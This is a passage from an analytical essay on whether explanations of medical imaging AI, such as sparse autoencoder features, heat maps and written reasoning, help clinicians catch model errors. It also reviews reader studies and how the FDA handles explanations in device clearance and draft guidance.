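Names based on a feature's strongest examples can easily mislead. Abdulaal and colleagues publish Claude's reasoning as it named one feature from the reports for its ten strongest examples. By Claude's own notes, eight reports described an enlarged heart and five described an abnormal aorta. Claude miscounted the enlarged hearts as seven, then named the feature as an enlarged heart "in conjunction with" an abnormal aorta. Its instructions were to join elements with "and" and avoid "or". An auditor who trusted that name would expect the feature to stay inactive for a patient with an enlarged heart and a normal aorta, but at least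 three of the ten reports described an enlarged heart without describing an abnormal aorta.

The usual way to check a feature's name is to test it on new examples, as Bouzid and colleagues did with text. Wesp and colleagues used an easier test, in which MedGemma matched names to the same images that had produced them. Testing on new examples catches names that are plainly wrong, but Bouzid and colleagues drew their positive examples from the strongest fifth of activations and their negative ones from cases where the feature was off, so their test doesn't cover the many patients in whom the activation is weak. A feature that responds strongly to chest tubes and weakly to several unrelated things would still pass as a chest-tube feature.

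Another objection is that an SAE can find plausible features in a network that has learned nothing. Scans of the liver resemble each other, and even random weights will turn similar images into similar activations, which an SAE can group together. Similarly, Glocker and colleagues found in their chest X-ray experiments that probes could partly predict race from a network with random weights.

Wesp and colleagues included such a control, an untrained version of BiomedParse. In some settings, its SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as the trained model's SAE (up to 91.5% of the variation, compared with 94.1%), so good reconstruction proves little. Other measures separated the two. The untrained network's features supported an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65. The researchers also scored how consistently a feature's top images showed the same organs. The best settings scored 0.20 for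 the untrained network, 0.39 for trained BiomedParse and 0.71 for DINOv3.

The trained models' features clearly contain more anatomy, which answers part of the objection. But the researchers left the untrained network out of the naming test because they said it lacked meaningful structure, so we don't know whether MedGemma would have given that network's features convincing names too. If MedGemma had matched 50 of 100 names correctly for the untrained network, the scores of 70 and 83 would look much less impressive.

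A more practical objection is that simpler methods often do as well. Wesp and colleagues' best SAE settings recovered 90.2% of the full embedding's AUROC for BiomedParse and 93.0% for DINOv3, so a plain classifier on the embedding did better for both models. In predicting prostate cancer relapse, before any features were removed, the SAE gained about 0.01 on familiar setups and lost 0.005 on unfamiliar ones. Training a linear probe on hospital labels is a quicker and more reliable way to detect a laboratory's signature than reading through thousands of feature names.

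Defenders of SAEs can fairly argue that accuracy is the wrong basis for comparing them with probes, because an SAE, unlike a probe, can help an auditor who doesn't yet know what problem to look for. The best evidence for this so far is the drain experiment described earlier, in which a language model picked out chest drains from pictures of SAE features. The evidence from pathology is weaker, because the scanner-related features looked like tissue and could be identified only from the labels.

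None of these SAE studies measured whether using the features helped people catch more of a model's errors. The pathologists compared images, the radiologist corrected reports, and language models did most of the remaining evaluation. Bouzid and colleagues have published their SAE for MAIRA-2 with a name for nearly every feature, so researchers could now give two groups of radiologists the same faulty reports, show one group the active features, and count how many wrong sentences each group finds.

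## Experiments on whether explanations help doctors catch AI errors

Researchers have run many experiments with simpler explanations, mostly heat maps and boxes drawn on the image. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same kinds of case with and without an aid, and researchers compare their answers. Some clinicians rely too little on the AI and dismiss good advice. Others accept bad advice without checking it properly because it came from a computer, which researchers call automation bias.

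A heat map could reduce automation bias by showing that the software relied on the wrong part of the image. It could also increase the bias, because advice with a picture looks better supported. Many studies report only average accuracy, which can improve whether the bias falls or rises.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose a doctor has to answer yes or no about each X-ray, and an AI gives its own answer. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let $p$ be the share of these disputed cases in which the AI is right. Adding an explanation changes how often the doctor accepts the AI's answer, by $\Delta_R$ when the answer is right and by $\Delta_W$ when it is wrong. The doctor's accuracy in disputed cases then changes by

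$$p\,\Delta_R-(1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

An explanation that improved the doctor's judgement would make $\Delta_R$ positive and $\Delta_W$ negative, and both changes would raise accuracy. But accuracy also rises if the doctor accepts more advice, whether right or wrong, provided $p$ is high enough.

In this invented example, the doctor and the AI disagree about 200 X-rays, and the AI is right about 150 of them, so $p$ = 0.75.

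| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 150) | 90 (60%) | 108 (72%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 50) | 15 (30%) | 27 (54%) |
| AI errors caught (of 50) | 35 | 23 |
| Correct final answers (of 200) | 125 | 131 |

The formula gives 0.75 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.03, so accuracy in disputed cases rises by three percentage points, but the doctor catches 12 fewer of the AI's errors. A study that used only cases where the AI's advice was right would have found a 12-point gain and missed the drop in errors caught.

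Six more patients get the right diagnosis, so a hospital might be satisfied with this heat map, but the gain depends on the AI staying accurate. With these acceptance rates, the heat map would reduce the number of correct diagnoses if $p$ fell below two thirds, which could happen if the hospital changed its scanners. The heat map would also make the doctor less likely to notice the problem.

The formula leaves out cases where the doctor and the AI start with the same wrong answer. An explanation could help there too, by making the doctor reconsider.

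### A model that judged patients by their age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of heat maps on a faulty model. Its participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

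Participants first assessed two patients without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heat maps. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
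|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps gave clinicians a good chance to notice the bias, because they highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

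With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have had no effect, or they may have restored more than half of the lost accuracy. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would be about four points less accurate than with no AI.

The estimates are slightly better with heat maps for both models, so this experiment gives no sign that the maps increased automation bias. A rough calculation from the same estimates suggests that AI assistance without heat maps would do more harm than good if over 20% of predictions came from the biased model. With heat maps, the threshold would be 33%. Both thresholds are very uncertain, and the results compare two models, not right and wrong individual predictions.

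According to Jabbour, one reason the maps didn't help more is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A collarbone highlighted on the map is puzzling unless the clinician knows that a network can estimate age from bones. The participants also weren't radiologists, who might have been quicker to question a pneumonia prediction based on anything outside the lungs.

Specialists have not clearly gained more from heat maps, though. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The last gain, about seven more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the conditions in that order, so some of the improvement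 could also come from looking at the scans again.

### When the advice is always right

Other experiments have used marks drawn on the image, which avoid the technical faults of heat maps. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 doctors chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Some of the doctors were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. In some cases, marks on the X-ray showed where the suggested condition was visible. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI or to a human radiologist.

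The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency medicine doctors (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). The paper's title emphasises the benefit to non-specialists, but its main statistical model included no test of whether the two groups benefited differently, and the gap of about two points could easily be chance. On the hardest of the six X-rays in the analysis, the marks seemed to help radiologists substantially too.

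All the advice in this experiment was right, so $p$ is 1 in the formula and only $\Delta_R$ remains. The study therefore can't show whether the marks helped doctors evaluate the advice or just made them more willing to accept it. One result suggests that willingness played a part. For X-rays without marks, attributing the advice to an AI instead of a human multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.10. For advice attributed to a human, adding the marks multiplied the odds by 2.30. Knowing whether advice came from an AI can't help doctors check a diagnosis, so the AI label probably worked by making them more likely to accept the advice.

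In one experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI, six right and two wrong. The experiment tested two kinds of explanation, both prepared by three radiologists. Local explanations apply to the individual patient, and here they were boxes around the regions said to have influenced the AI. Global explanations describe how the AI works in general. For these, physicians saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease and were told that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar. The table gives the share of correct final diagnoses.

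| Advice | With boxes | With typical X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Averaged over the six cases in which the AI was right and the two in which it was wrong, accuracy was 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical X-rays. The whole advantage of boxes comes from the cases in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, roughly three quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. The 2.5-point difference in those cases could be chance, because each group had only about 220 readings, which implies a standard error of around four points.

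Physicians also agreed with the AI more readily and after less thought when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the effect.

The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation. It therefore can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none, or how much of the poor performance when the advice was wrong was due to the advice rather than to difficult X-rays.

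### Trust, approval and decisions

Many studies survey clinicians about how much they trust the AI or like its explanations. The answers can be misleading about what clinicians will do when the AI is wrong.

*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) tested Grad-CAM heat maps with 12 UK radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports. Each assessed 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder, looking first at the X-rays, then at the heat maps and finally at the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. The radiographers as a group agreed with the AI's verdict on 26 of 30 examinations, but individual radiographers disagreed with the heat maps 45.8% of the time when an examination was abnormal. A doctor who judged this AI by its heat maps would have rejected many verdicts that the group considered right.

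The radiographers trusted the AI more when its heat map matched their own view of where the problem was. Trust had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.58 with agreement on the location, depending on the statistic, compared with 0.31 to 0.37 for agreement with the AI's verdict. This could help radiographers reject bad advice when the map is in the wrong place, but not when they and the AI make the same mistake, because a matching map would then reassure even a careful reader. The study couldn't separate these cases because it treated the radiographers' most common answer as the truth. The radiographers almost never said that the AI's feedback would change their diagnosis (0.7%).

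In a study of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, explanations lowered trust without clearly affecting decisions. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, asked 20 Dutch radiologists to assess seven CT scans each, before and after seeing an AI's findings. For half of them, the software also explained its findings by listing each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location. Trust fell significantly in that half.

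Across both groups' 140 assessments, radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27, their estimate of cancer risk in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. The number of changes did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 10%, so it could have missed a smaller one.

Ewals and colleagues suggest that trust fell because the listed characteristics didn't always support the AI's estimate of the cancer risk. That would be a reasonable reaction, because two radiologists had written the list and the model had not used it. The study provides less evidence about false alarms, because all seven patients had lung cancer. Most changes to the radiologists' assessments were towards more nodules, a higher risk or earlier follow-up. An explanation that made radiologists more willing to accept any warning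 would have produced good results for these patients.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten UK radiologists to determine how far lung cancer had spread in three patients, a task called staging. For each patient, the radiologists gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI recommendation, and then saw an explanation. They could revise their answer at each step. The researchers deliberately introduced an error into one of the three recommendations each radiologist saw. The explanations were a heat map, a plot of broader concepts the AI had supposedly learned, and a decision tree showing its rules.

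The radiologists said all three explanations would make them more likely to adopt the AI than if it gave no reasons. But only one radiologist in the study revised a staging after seeing an explanation, so explanations can have led radiologists to catch at most one of the ten planted errors. Many radiologists may have rejected the altered advice before seeing an explanation, since they averaged almost 15 years' experience and had already staged the patient themselves.

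The paper also reports that radiologists found all three explanations significantly useful for deciding whether to accept or reject advice. However, the significance test compared their ratings on a five-point scale with the lowest possible score, 1. Any rating above 1 counted in the explanation's favour, so the result shows only that the radiologists didn't consider the explanations useless.

In the interviews, which are more informative, participants often blamed the explanation when it revealed faulty reasoning by the AI. For instance, the concept plots exposed the AI's oversimplified rule based on distance from the main tumour, and radiologists criticised the plots as clinically irrelevant. A company that chose explanations based on doctors' preferences could therefore discard one that exposes faults.

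There is less evidence from pathology. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment by Evans and colleagues (2022) in which pathologists and other professionals in the field saw saliency maps on tissue images. About 70% agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. This result is about trust in the AI, so it doesn't show whether participants caught more of its errors.

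*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' trust in the AI's high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. With explanations, the average trust rating rose from 6.74 to 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and from 6.67 to 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Clinicians saw the AI's confidence only when they saw the explanations, and even then they trusted low-confidence predictions as much as high-confidence ones.

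Few researchers check whether trust in healthcare AI is justified. Strong, Rogers and colleagues' *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 asked participants to report their own trust or confidence, and only six measured whether trust matched the AI's performance.

### Thirteen studies and three answers

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed experiments from across medicine with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

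This count gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and "no effect" often means the result was too uncertain to tell whether there was an effect. Jabbour and colleagues' study is one of the six, although its estimates slightly favour heat maps.

The five improvements are also weaker evidence of error-catching than they seem:

- Gaube and colleagues gave doctors only right advice.
- So did *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024).
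- The experiment with 220 physicians compared two kinds of explanation, so its improvement is an advantage of boxes over typical X-rays.
- In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, explanations increased acceptance of right advice, which improved performance, but they also led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often.
- For the remaining study, on a retinal disease, the review gives no separate result for wrong advice.

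Explanations can therefore improve average performance without improving judgement. Senoner and colleagues' experiment is much like the invented example with 200 X-rays, in which gains when the advice was right outweighed losses when it was wrong.

The two harmful results came from an experiment on skin cancer and one with specialist optometrists. Jackson and colleagues' interpretation also fits the formula: explanations can lead people to accept more wrong advice, and if the AI is wrong often enough, the losses outweigh the gains.

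Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. In two of the reviewed studies, one on diagnosing COVID-19 and one on suicide prevention, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong. Good explanations should do this, although lower trust doesn't guarantee a better decision. Strong and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. However, they also list it among three studies in which reliance on the AI was associated with over-reliance or related biases.

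### Expertise and the kind of explanation

Differences in who took part probably explain some of the disagreement between studies. If a doctor and an AI are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree, so $p$ is 0.5 regardless of their accuracy. A less accurate doctor should defer to the same AI more often.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently of the doctor's. A radiologist who is also right 90% of the time has $p$ = 0.5. For a non-specialist who is right 75% of the time, the AI alone is right in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of all cases and the doctor alone in 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5%, so

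$$p=\frac{0.225}{0.225+0.075}=0.75$$

If both doctors responded to the heat map as in the invented example, it would raise the non-specialist's accuracy in disputed cases by three points and lower the radiologist's by six. The same explanation could then succeed in one study and fail in another even if people responded to it the same way in both.

Jackson and colleagues found that experts trusted AI less or considered it less helpful than non-experts did in four of the five studies that examined this, and two studies found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. This caution makes sense for a doctor who is about as accurate as the software. But it also limits how much an explanation can help, because an expert may reject correct advice no matter how well the software justifies it.

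In the experiment with 220 physicians, when the AI's advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers had drawn more precise boxes for high-confidence advice, so the pattern could reflect the reported confidence, the precision of the boxes or both. A radiologist may need little help with an obvious abnormality but benefit from a second look at a subtle one.

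The kind of explanation also matters, though the evidence doesn't establish which kind is best. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations of individual decisions did better than descriptions of how the AI works in general. Two studies that compared kinds of individual-decision explanations found no difference in performance. In Baskerville and colleagues' study, six of the ten radiologists liked heat maps best, mainly because they were easy to use. The decision trees explained the staging more fully but took more effort to read.

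Busy clinicians may not examine explanations carefully. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews about cancer prescriptions in which doctors and pharmacists skipped long, repetitive or irrelevant explanations, or used explanations to confirm what they already thought. In a later study of 41 practitioners, explanations made participants more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify wrong ones.

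### Written reasons and information from inside the model

Recent AI systems can also explain their answers in writing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations in radiology. According to the trade summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026), radiologists performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and they also relied on the model more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, which doctors routinely use among themselves, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

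This is encouraging, because a reader can check each step against the image and the patient's history. The steps may not describe how the model reached its answer, though. A radiologist who finds a mistake in them has good reason to doubt the advice, but the model may have relied on a shortcut even if every step is sound.

None of the experiments described here gave clinicians a circuit or a list of SAE features. The closest was Baskerville and colleagues' concept plot, meant to show what the AI had learned from many patients. Most participants liked it least, partly because they found the format hard to interpret. This is a reason to doubt that showing doctors thousands of feature names would help, but it is weak evidence about a short, well-tested list, and the plot was simulated.

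*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a larger experiment on edited images that show what would change the AI's answer. The 118 participants saw either these images or one of two kinds of explanation that highlight important parts of the original image. The edited images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and none of those measures counts errors caught.

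### Error rates in the laboratory and the hospital

Experiments need to include enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. The 220 physicians received wrong advice in a quarter of their cases, Baskerville and colleagues altered one recommendation in three, and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' study came from the biased model. A product in routine use should be wrong much less often. Average accuracy would then be an even worse measure of how well doctors catch errors, because the rare failures would hardly affect it.

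Clinicians might also behave differently after months of mostly good advice. They could learn which explanations accompany bad predictions, or stop looking at explanations. The experiments don't show whether either happens. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, two took place in real clinical settings, one followed decisions over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on how well they and the AI were performing.

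## What regulators ask for

A regulator usually decides whether a company may sell an imaging device before most hospitals have used it, so the decision depends on evidence from the company. In the United States, makers of imaging software usually file a 510(k), in which they argue that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An explanation of how the model works could be used at several points in this process, but the FDA rarely has to rely on one.

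### A chest X-ray product compared with a fracture detector

The FDA cleared Rayvolve AZchest, made by the French company AZmed, on 28 August 2026 (FDA, 2026). The software looks for a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, consolidation, and a heart that is too wide relative to the chest on chest X-rays. AZmed compared it with another of its products, which looks for broken bones.

| | Existing product | Rayvolve AZchest |
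|---|---|---|
| Images | X-rays of bones and joints | Frontal chest X-rays |
| Findings | Fractures, dislocations, fluid in joints | The four chest findings |
| Users | Radiologists and emergency physicians | Radiologists |
| Role | Aid during the first reading | Aid for a second reading |
| Patients | Adults and children | Aged 18 and over |

AZmed argued that both products use the same deep learning architecture and do the same job, which is to help a doctor by marking abnormalities on the image. It also cited a GE Healthcare product as evidence that software for marking chest X-rays was already well established.

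AZmed states in its public summary that the "fundamental mechanism of action" of its two products is identical, meaning that both assist the doctor with graphical overlays. But a network trained on wrists and one trained on lungs respond to different things and may have learned different shortcuts. The comparison therefore reveals little about how the new network reaches its answers, and the case for its safety depends on tests with chest X-rays. AZmed cites tests of the software alone and a study of doctors using it.

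AZchest includes something close to a saliency map. For a collapsed lung, the radiologist can choose to see a contour instead of a box. A collapsed lung often appears as a thin curve, and a box around it would cover a lot of healthy lung. The software derives the contour from the network's feature maps, which are grids of activations like those that Grad-CAM uses. AZmed describes the contour as a "confidence distribution" to guide the eye and does not claim that it measures the exact edge of the lung.

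AZmed argued that the contour introduces no fundamentally new technology, partly because drawing it can't change the software's positive or negative result. The contour could still change the doctor's answer, so the manual tells users that the disease may extend beyond it and that they must always inspect the original image. These warnings are sensible precautions against over-reliance, but they don't help a radiologist tell what the network responded to. A chest drain often lies in the same space as the trapped air, so a contour there could look right even if the network had detected the drain.

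### A recipe for the model

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices. FDA guidance does not bind companies, even when final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finalising the draft as a second-tier goal. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made it a top priority for fiscal 2027. It was still a draft in October 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the January 2025 wording, including a warning about visualisations, is still the latest.

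In the draft, the FDA asks companies to describe the network's architecture and parameters, the training method, any earlier model the network was built from, and how they chose its thresholds. The description should be detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". The FDA recommends a much less detailed public summary, which names the class of model, such as a convolutional network or a transformer, and describes its limitations, data and performance. In the draft's sample summary, for an invented heart test, the architecture entry is just "Convolutional Neural Network".

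Even the full technical description covers how to build a model more than how the model reaches its answers. An engineer could use such a description to rebuild the collapsed-lung classifier exactly without learning that it relied on chest drains. Similarly, according to the draft, even comprehensive information about a complex network's inputs, nodes and weights may not let users fully understand the basis for a recommendation.

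In the draft, the FDA also calls the model "part of the mechanism of action" of an AI device. Yet it asks for a clear account of how the company collected, labelled and used its data, rather than evidence about the model's internal computations.

### Testing the software alone

In a standalone test, the company runs the software on cases with known diagnoses, without a doctor. The draft generally recommends external validation and says the developers should not have access to the test cases. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The company should also set its criteria for success before the test.

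The invented heart test shows what the agency has in mind. The software looks for "Disease X" in electrical recordings of the heart from 25,000 patients, 20% of whom have the disease. It detects 84% of the diseased patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 83% of the healthy ones (its specificity). The share of positive results that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is

$$\frac{0.20\times0.84}{0.20\times0.84+0.80\times0.17}=\frac{0.168}{0.304}\approx0.55$$

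To succeed, the software needed a 95% confidence interval whose lower end was at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value. It met both requirements, and meeting them doesn't require anyone to know which part of the heartbeat it uses.

The draft discusses shortcuts at some length, with examples such as a collection of skin photographs in which every melanoma has a ruler beside it. It warns that spurious correlations are particularly hard to spot if the training and test data share them, or if people can't understand the variables the model uses. It responds by putting more weight on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data.

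Whether such a test would expose the chest-drain shortcut depends on the subgroups the company chooses. The draft recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital, equipment and other relevant confounding factors. Drains could be one of those other factors, but someone has to think of including them. The subgroups can also be small unless the company makes a specific claim about one. If a test included only 20 untreated collapsed lungs and the software found 14 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

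An explanation could be most useful for finding additional subgroups to test. Researchers found the heart-monitoring cables by clustering activations, and a list of SAE features included chest drains. A company could use such methods, then label enough cases in each subgroup and report the error rates. The FDA could then judge an ordinary test result without having to trust the method that suggested the subgroup.

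Some problems with standalone tests are unrelated to shortcuts. The draft warns about software that rejects "low-quality" images, since some of them may be difficult cases. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, 80 with clear signs and 20 with subtle ones. Two products each detect 76 of the clear cases and 40% of the subtle cases they read. The first reads every image and detects the disease in 84 patients. The second rejects 15 of the subtle cases and detects 78 of the remaining 85, so its reported sensitivity is 92%. If the rejected cases count as missed, as the FDA recommends for a worst-case check, its sensitivity falls to 78%. A heat map would not reveal this problem, because it shows nothing for rejected images.

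### Testing the software with doctors

For software that helps doctors interpret images, the draft says the main evidence of performance is typically a reader study comparing how doctors perform with and without the device.

Comparing doctors with and without the device can't isolate the effect of an explanation, because doctors using the device see its advice and any heat map together. A company would need a third condition, with the advice but no heat map. It would also need enough cases where the advice is wrong to measure how often doctors reject it. The draft includes no specific request for either.

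Appendix B does say that explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output. But they "could also significantly mislead users" if companies don't design them well and validate them for the people who will use them. Companies should therefore test them appropriately.

The draft leaves open which tests are appropriate. The randomisation test checks whether a map depends on what the network learned, while a reader study measures how the map affects doctors' decisions. A map could easily pass one and fail the other. I think a company that claims its map helps doctors catch errors should have to do both. If it claims only that the map helps doctors locate a finding, as AZmed does with its contour, a comparison with expert outlines and a reader study would be more relevant.

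The passage also lists greater user confidence as a benefit, but confidence helps only when the output is right. Appendix D, on usability, suggests a better measure for complex devices, which is to study how users interpreted the software's outputs and what they did next. Such a study could record whether radiologists looked again because of a misplaced heat map or ignored it.

### What a label can fix

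A device's labelling, which includes its manual, should describe the model's inputs and outputs, its data, its performance in important subgroups and its known limitations. If the software displays heat maps or other visualisations, the labelling should explain them. The company should also tell the FDA which displays users can switch on or off and how doing so might affect users' decisions.

The draft defines transparency as communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design in a form that people can understand and act on. This is broader than explaining an individual answer, and probably more useful to a hospital deciding what to buy. The draft also supports transparency by saying that appropriate information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. But that willingness is a poor measure of oversight, because good information about a bad device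 should make people less willing to use it.

The FDA also says that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in a subgroup, may not adequately control it. For example, if a company disclosed on the label that its software often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, it might still have to repair the model or limit its use.

### Monitoring after clearance

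A model can become less useful after clearance even if nobody changes it. If the Disease X software were used in a population where 5% of patients had the disease instead of 20%, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) would fall from 55% to 21%.

The draft recommends that manufacturers watch for changes in performance and their possible causes, including corrupted data and changes in patients, equipment or how people use the device. But the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k), unless the rules for that type of device require one. It can require a plan for devices that go through De Novo classification, which is for new types of device, or premarket approval, which is generally for the riskiest devices. Manufacturers on every route must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

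These reports will probably miss many shortcuts. If a radiologist and the software both overlook a collapsed lung, the hospital may never connect the harm with the software. Regular checks against confirmed diagnoses would be better, but diagnoses can take weeks to confirm and someone has to collect them.

Monitoring internal features could provide an earlier warning. A manufacturer could record how often a feature for chest drains or a particular scanner is active, and investigate if the rate suddenly changes. This wouldn't require confirmed diagnoses, but it also wouldn't show whether accuracy had changed. The draft suggests that a monitoring plan cover data and performance, but it doesn't specifically recommend monitoring internal features. Many changes, such as a new scanner, would be simpler to detect from the records attached to the images.

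A manufacturer that finds a problem may want to retrain the model. It can ask the FDA to authorise specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without further submissions. The retrained model might use different internal features, so any explanation supplied with the old version would need testing again.

### Clearance for a foundation model

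DeepHealth's Chest XRay, the foundation-model product that the FDA cleared in September 2026, took the same 510(k) route. It detects and locates nodules, consolidation, and abnormalities in the central chest and the space around the lungs. The company says the product is one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

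Public accounts of the clearance emphasise how broadly DeepHealth trained the model and what the product can detect. They provide no evidence about which internal parts produce its findings or whether anyone has tested those parts by ablation. The same underlying model also runs in a European product that, according to Imaging Technology News, analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year, but that number does not measure accuracy.

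In its draft, the FDA asks companies that build on a pre-trained model to specify the dataset used to train it and how they obtained the model. This may be the draft's most useful request for foundation models, because it would let reviewers check whether external test data had already been used in pre-training. When several findings rely on the same model, a hidden dependence on something like scanner type could also affect several of them at once. Testing each finding separately by scanner would be a straightforward way to check for this.

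DeepHealth says the foundation model should make it faster to add further findings. That makes repeated testing more important, because good results for nodules would not show that the same model can detect a newly added disease.

### When an explanation decides whether the rules apply

US law does give explanations a decisive role for some other medical software. Software that gives recommendations to health professionals can fall outside the FDA's device rules if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software covers both conditions.

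A program that recommends a drug dose might qualify for the exemption if it displays the patient's laboratory results, the relevant guideline and the calculation, because a doctor can then check each step. A network that reads chest X-rays would remain a regulated device even if it came with a perfect account of its internal workings.

This boundary seems reasonable, because a doctor can repeat a dose calculation but can't check a heat map over an X-ray the same way. However, doctors may not review advice even when they can. In the reader experiments, they often followed wrong advice with the evidence in front of them. The exemption would be safer if companies had to show that users could catch errors in practice.

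### Generative AI and judging competence

Generative AI makes testing harder because a model that writes reports can produce almost unlimited combinations of statements. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use such models and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), calls the proposed approach "competency-based". In professional training, that term means judging whether people can do the job. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and watch her work without studying how her brain produces her decisions. For a report-writing model, this approach would favour evidence of how well the model performs realistic tasks over evidence of how it works internally.

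The FDA's framework assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that drafts an X-ray report for a radiologist to check would score lower for independence than one that sends the same report to a patient. The two tools could use the same network, so a regulator could not tell which was riskier from an explanation of the network.

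The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and foundation-model developers, supports this structure but wants refinements. It argues that the framework should guide risk management and the evidence the FDA expects, and that "device" should not include software outside the legal definition. Its members would benefit from a narrower scope, but the distinction between autonomy and consequences is still useful.

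The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials were still discussing how to build suitable frameworks in October. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027, according to Taylor, so the August paper is best read as a proposal.

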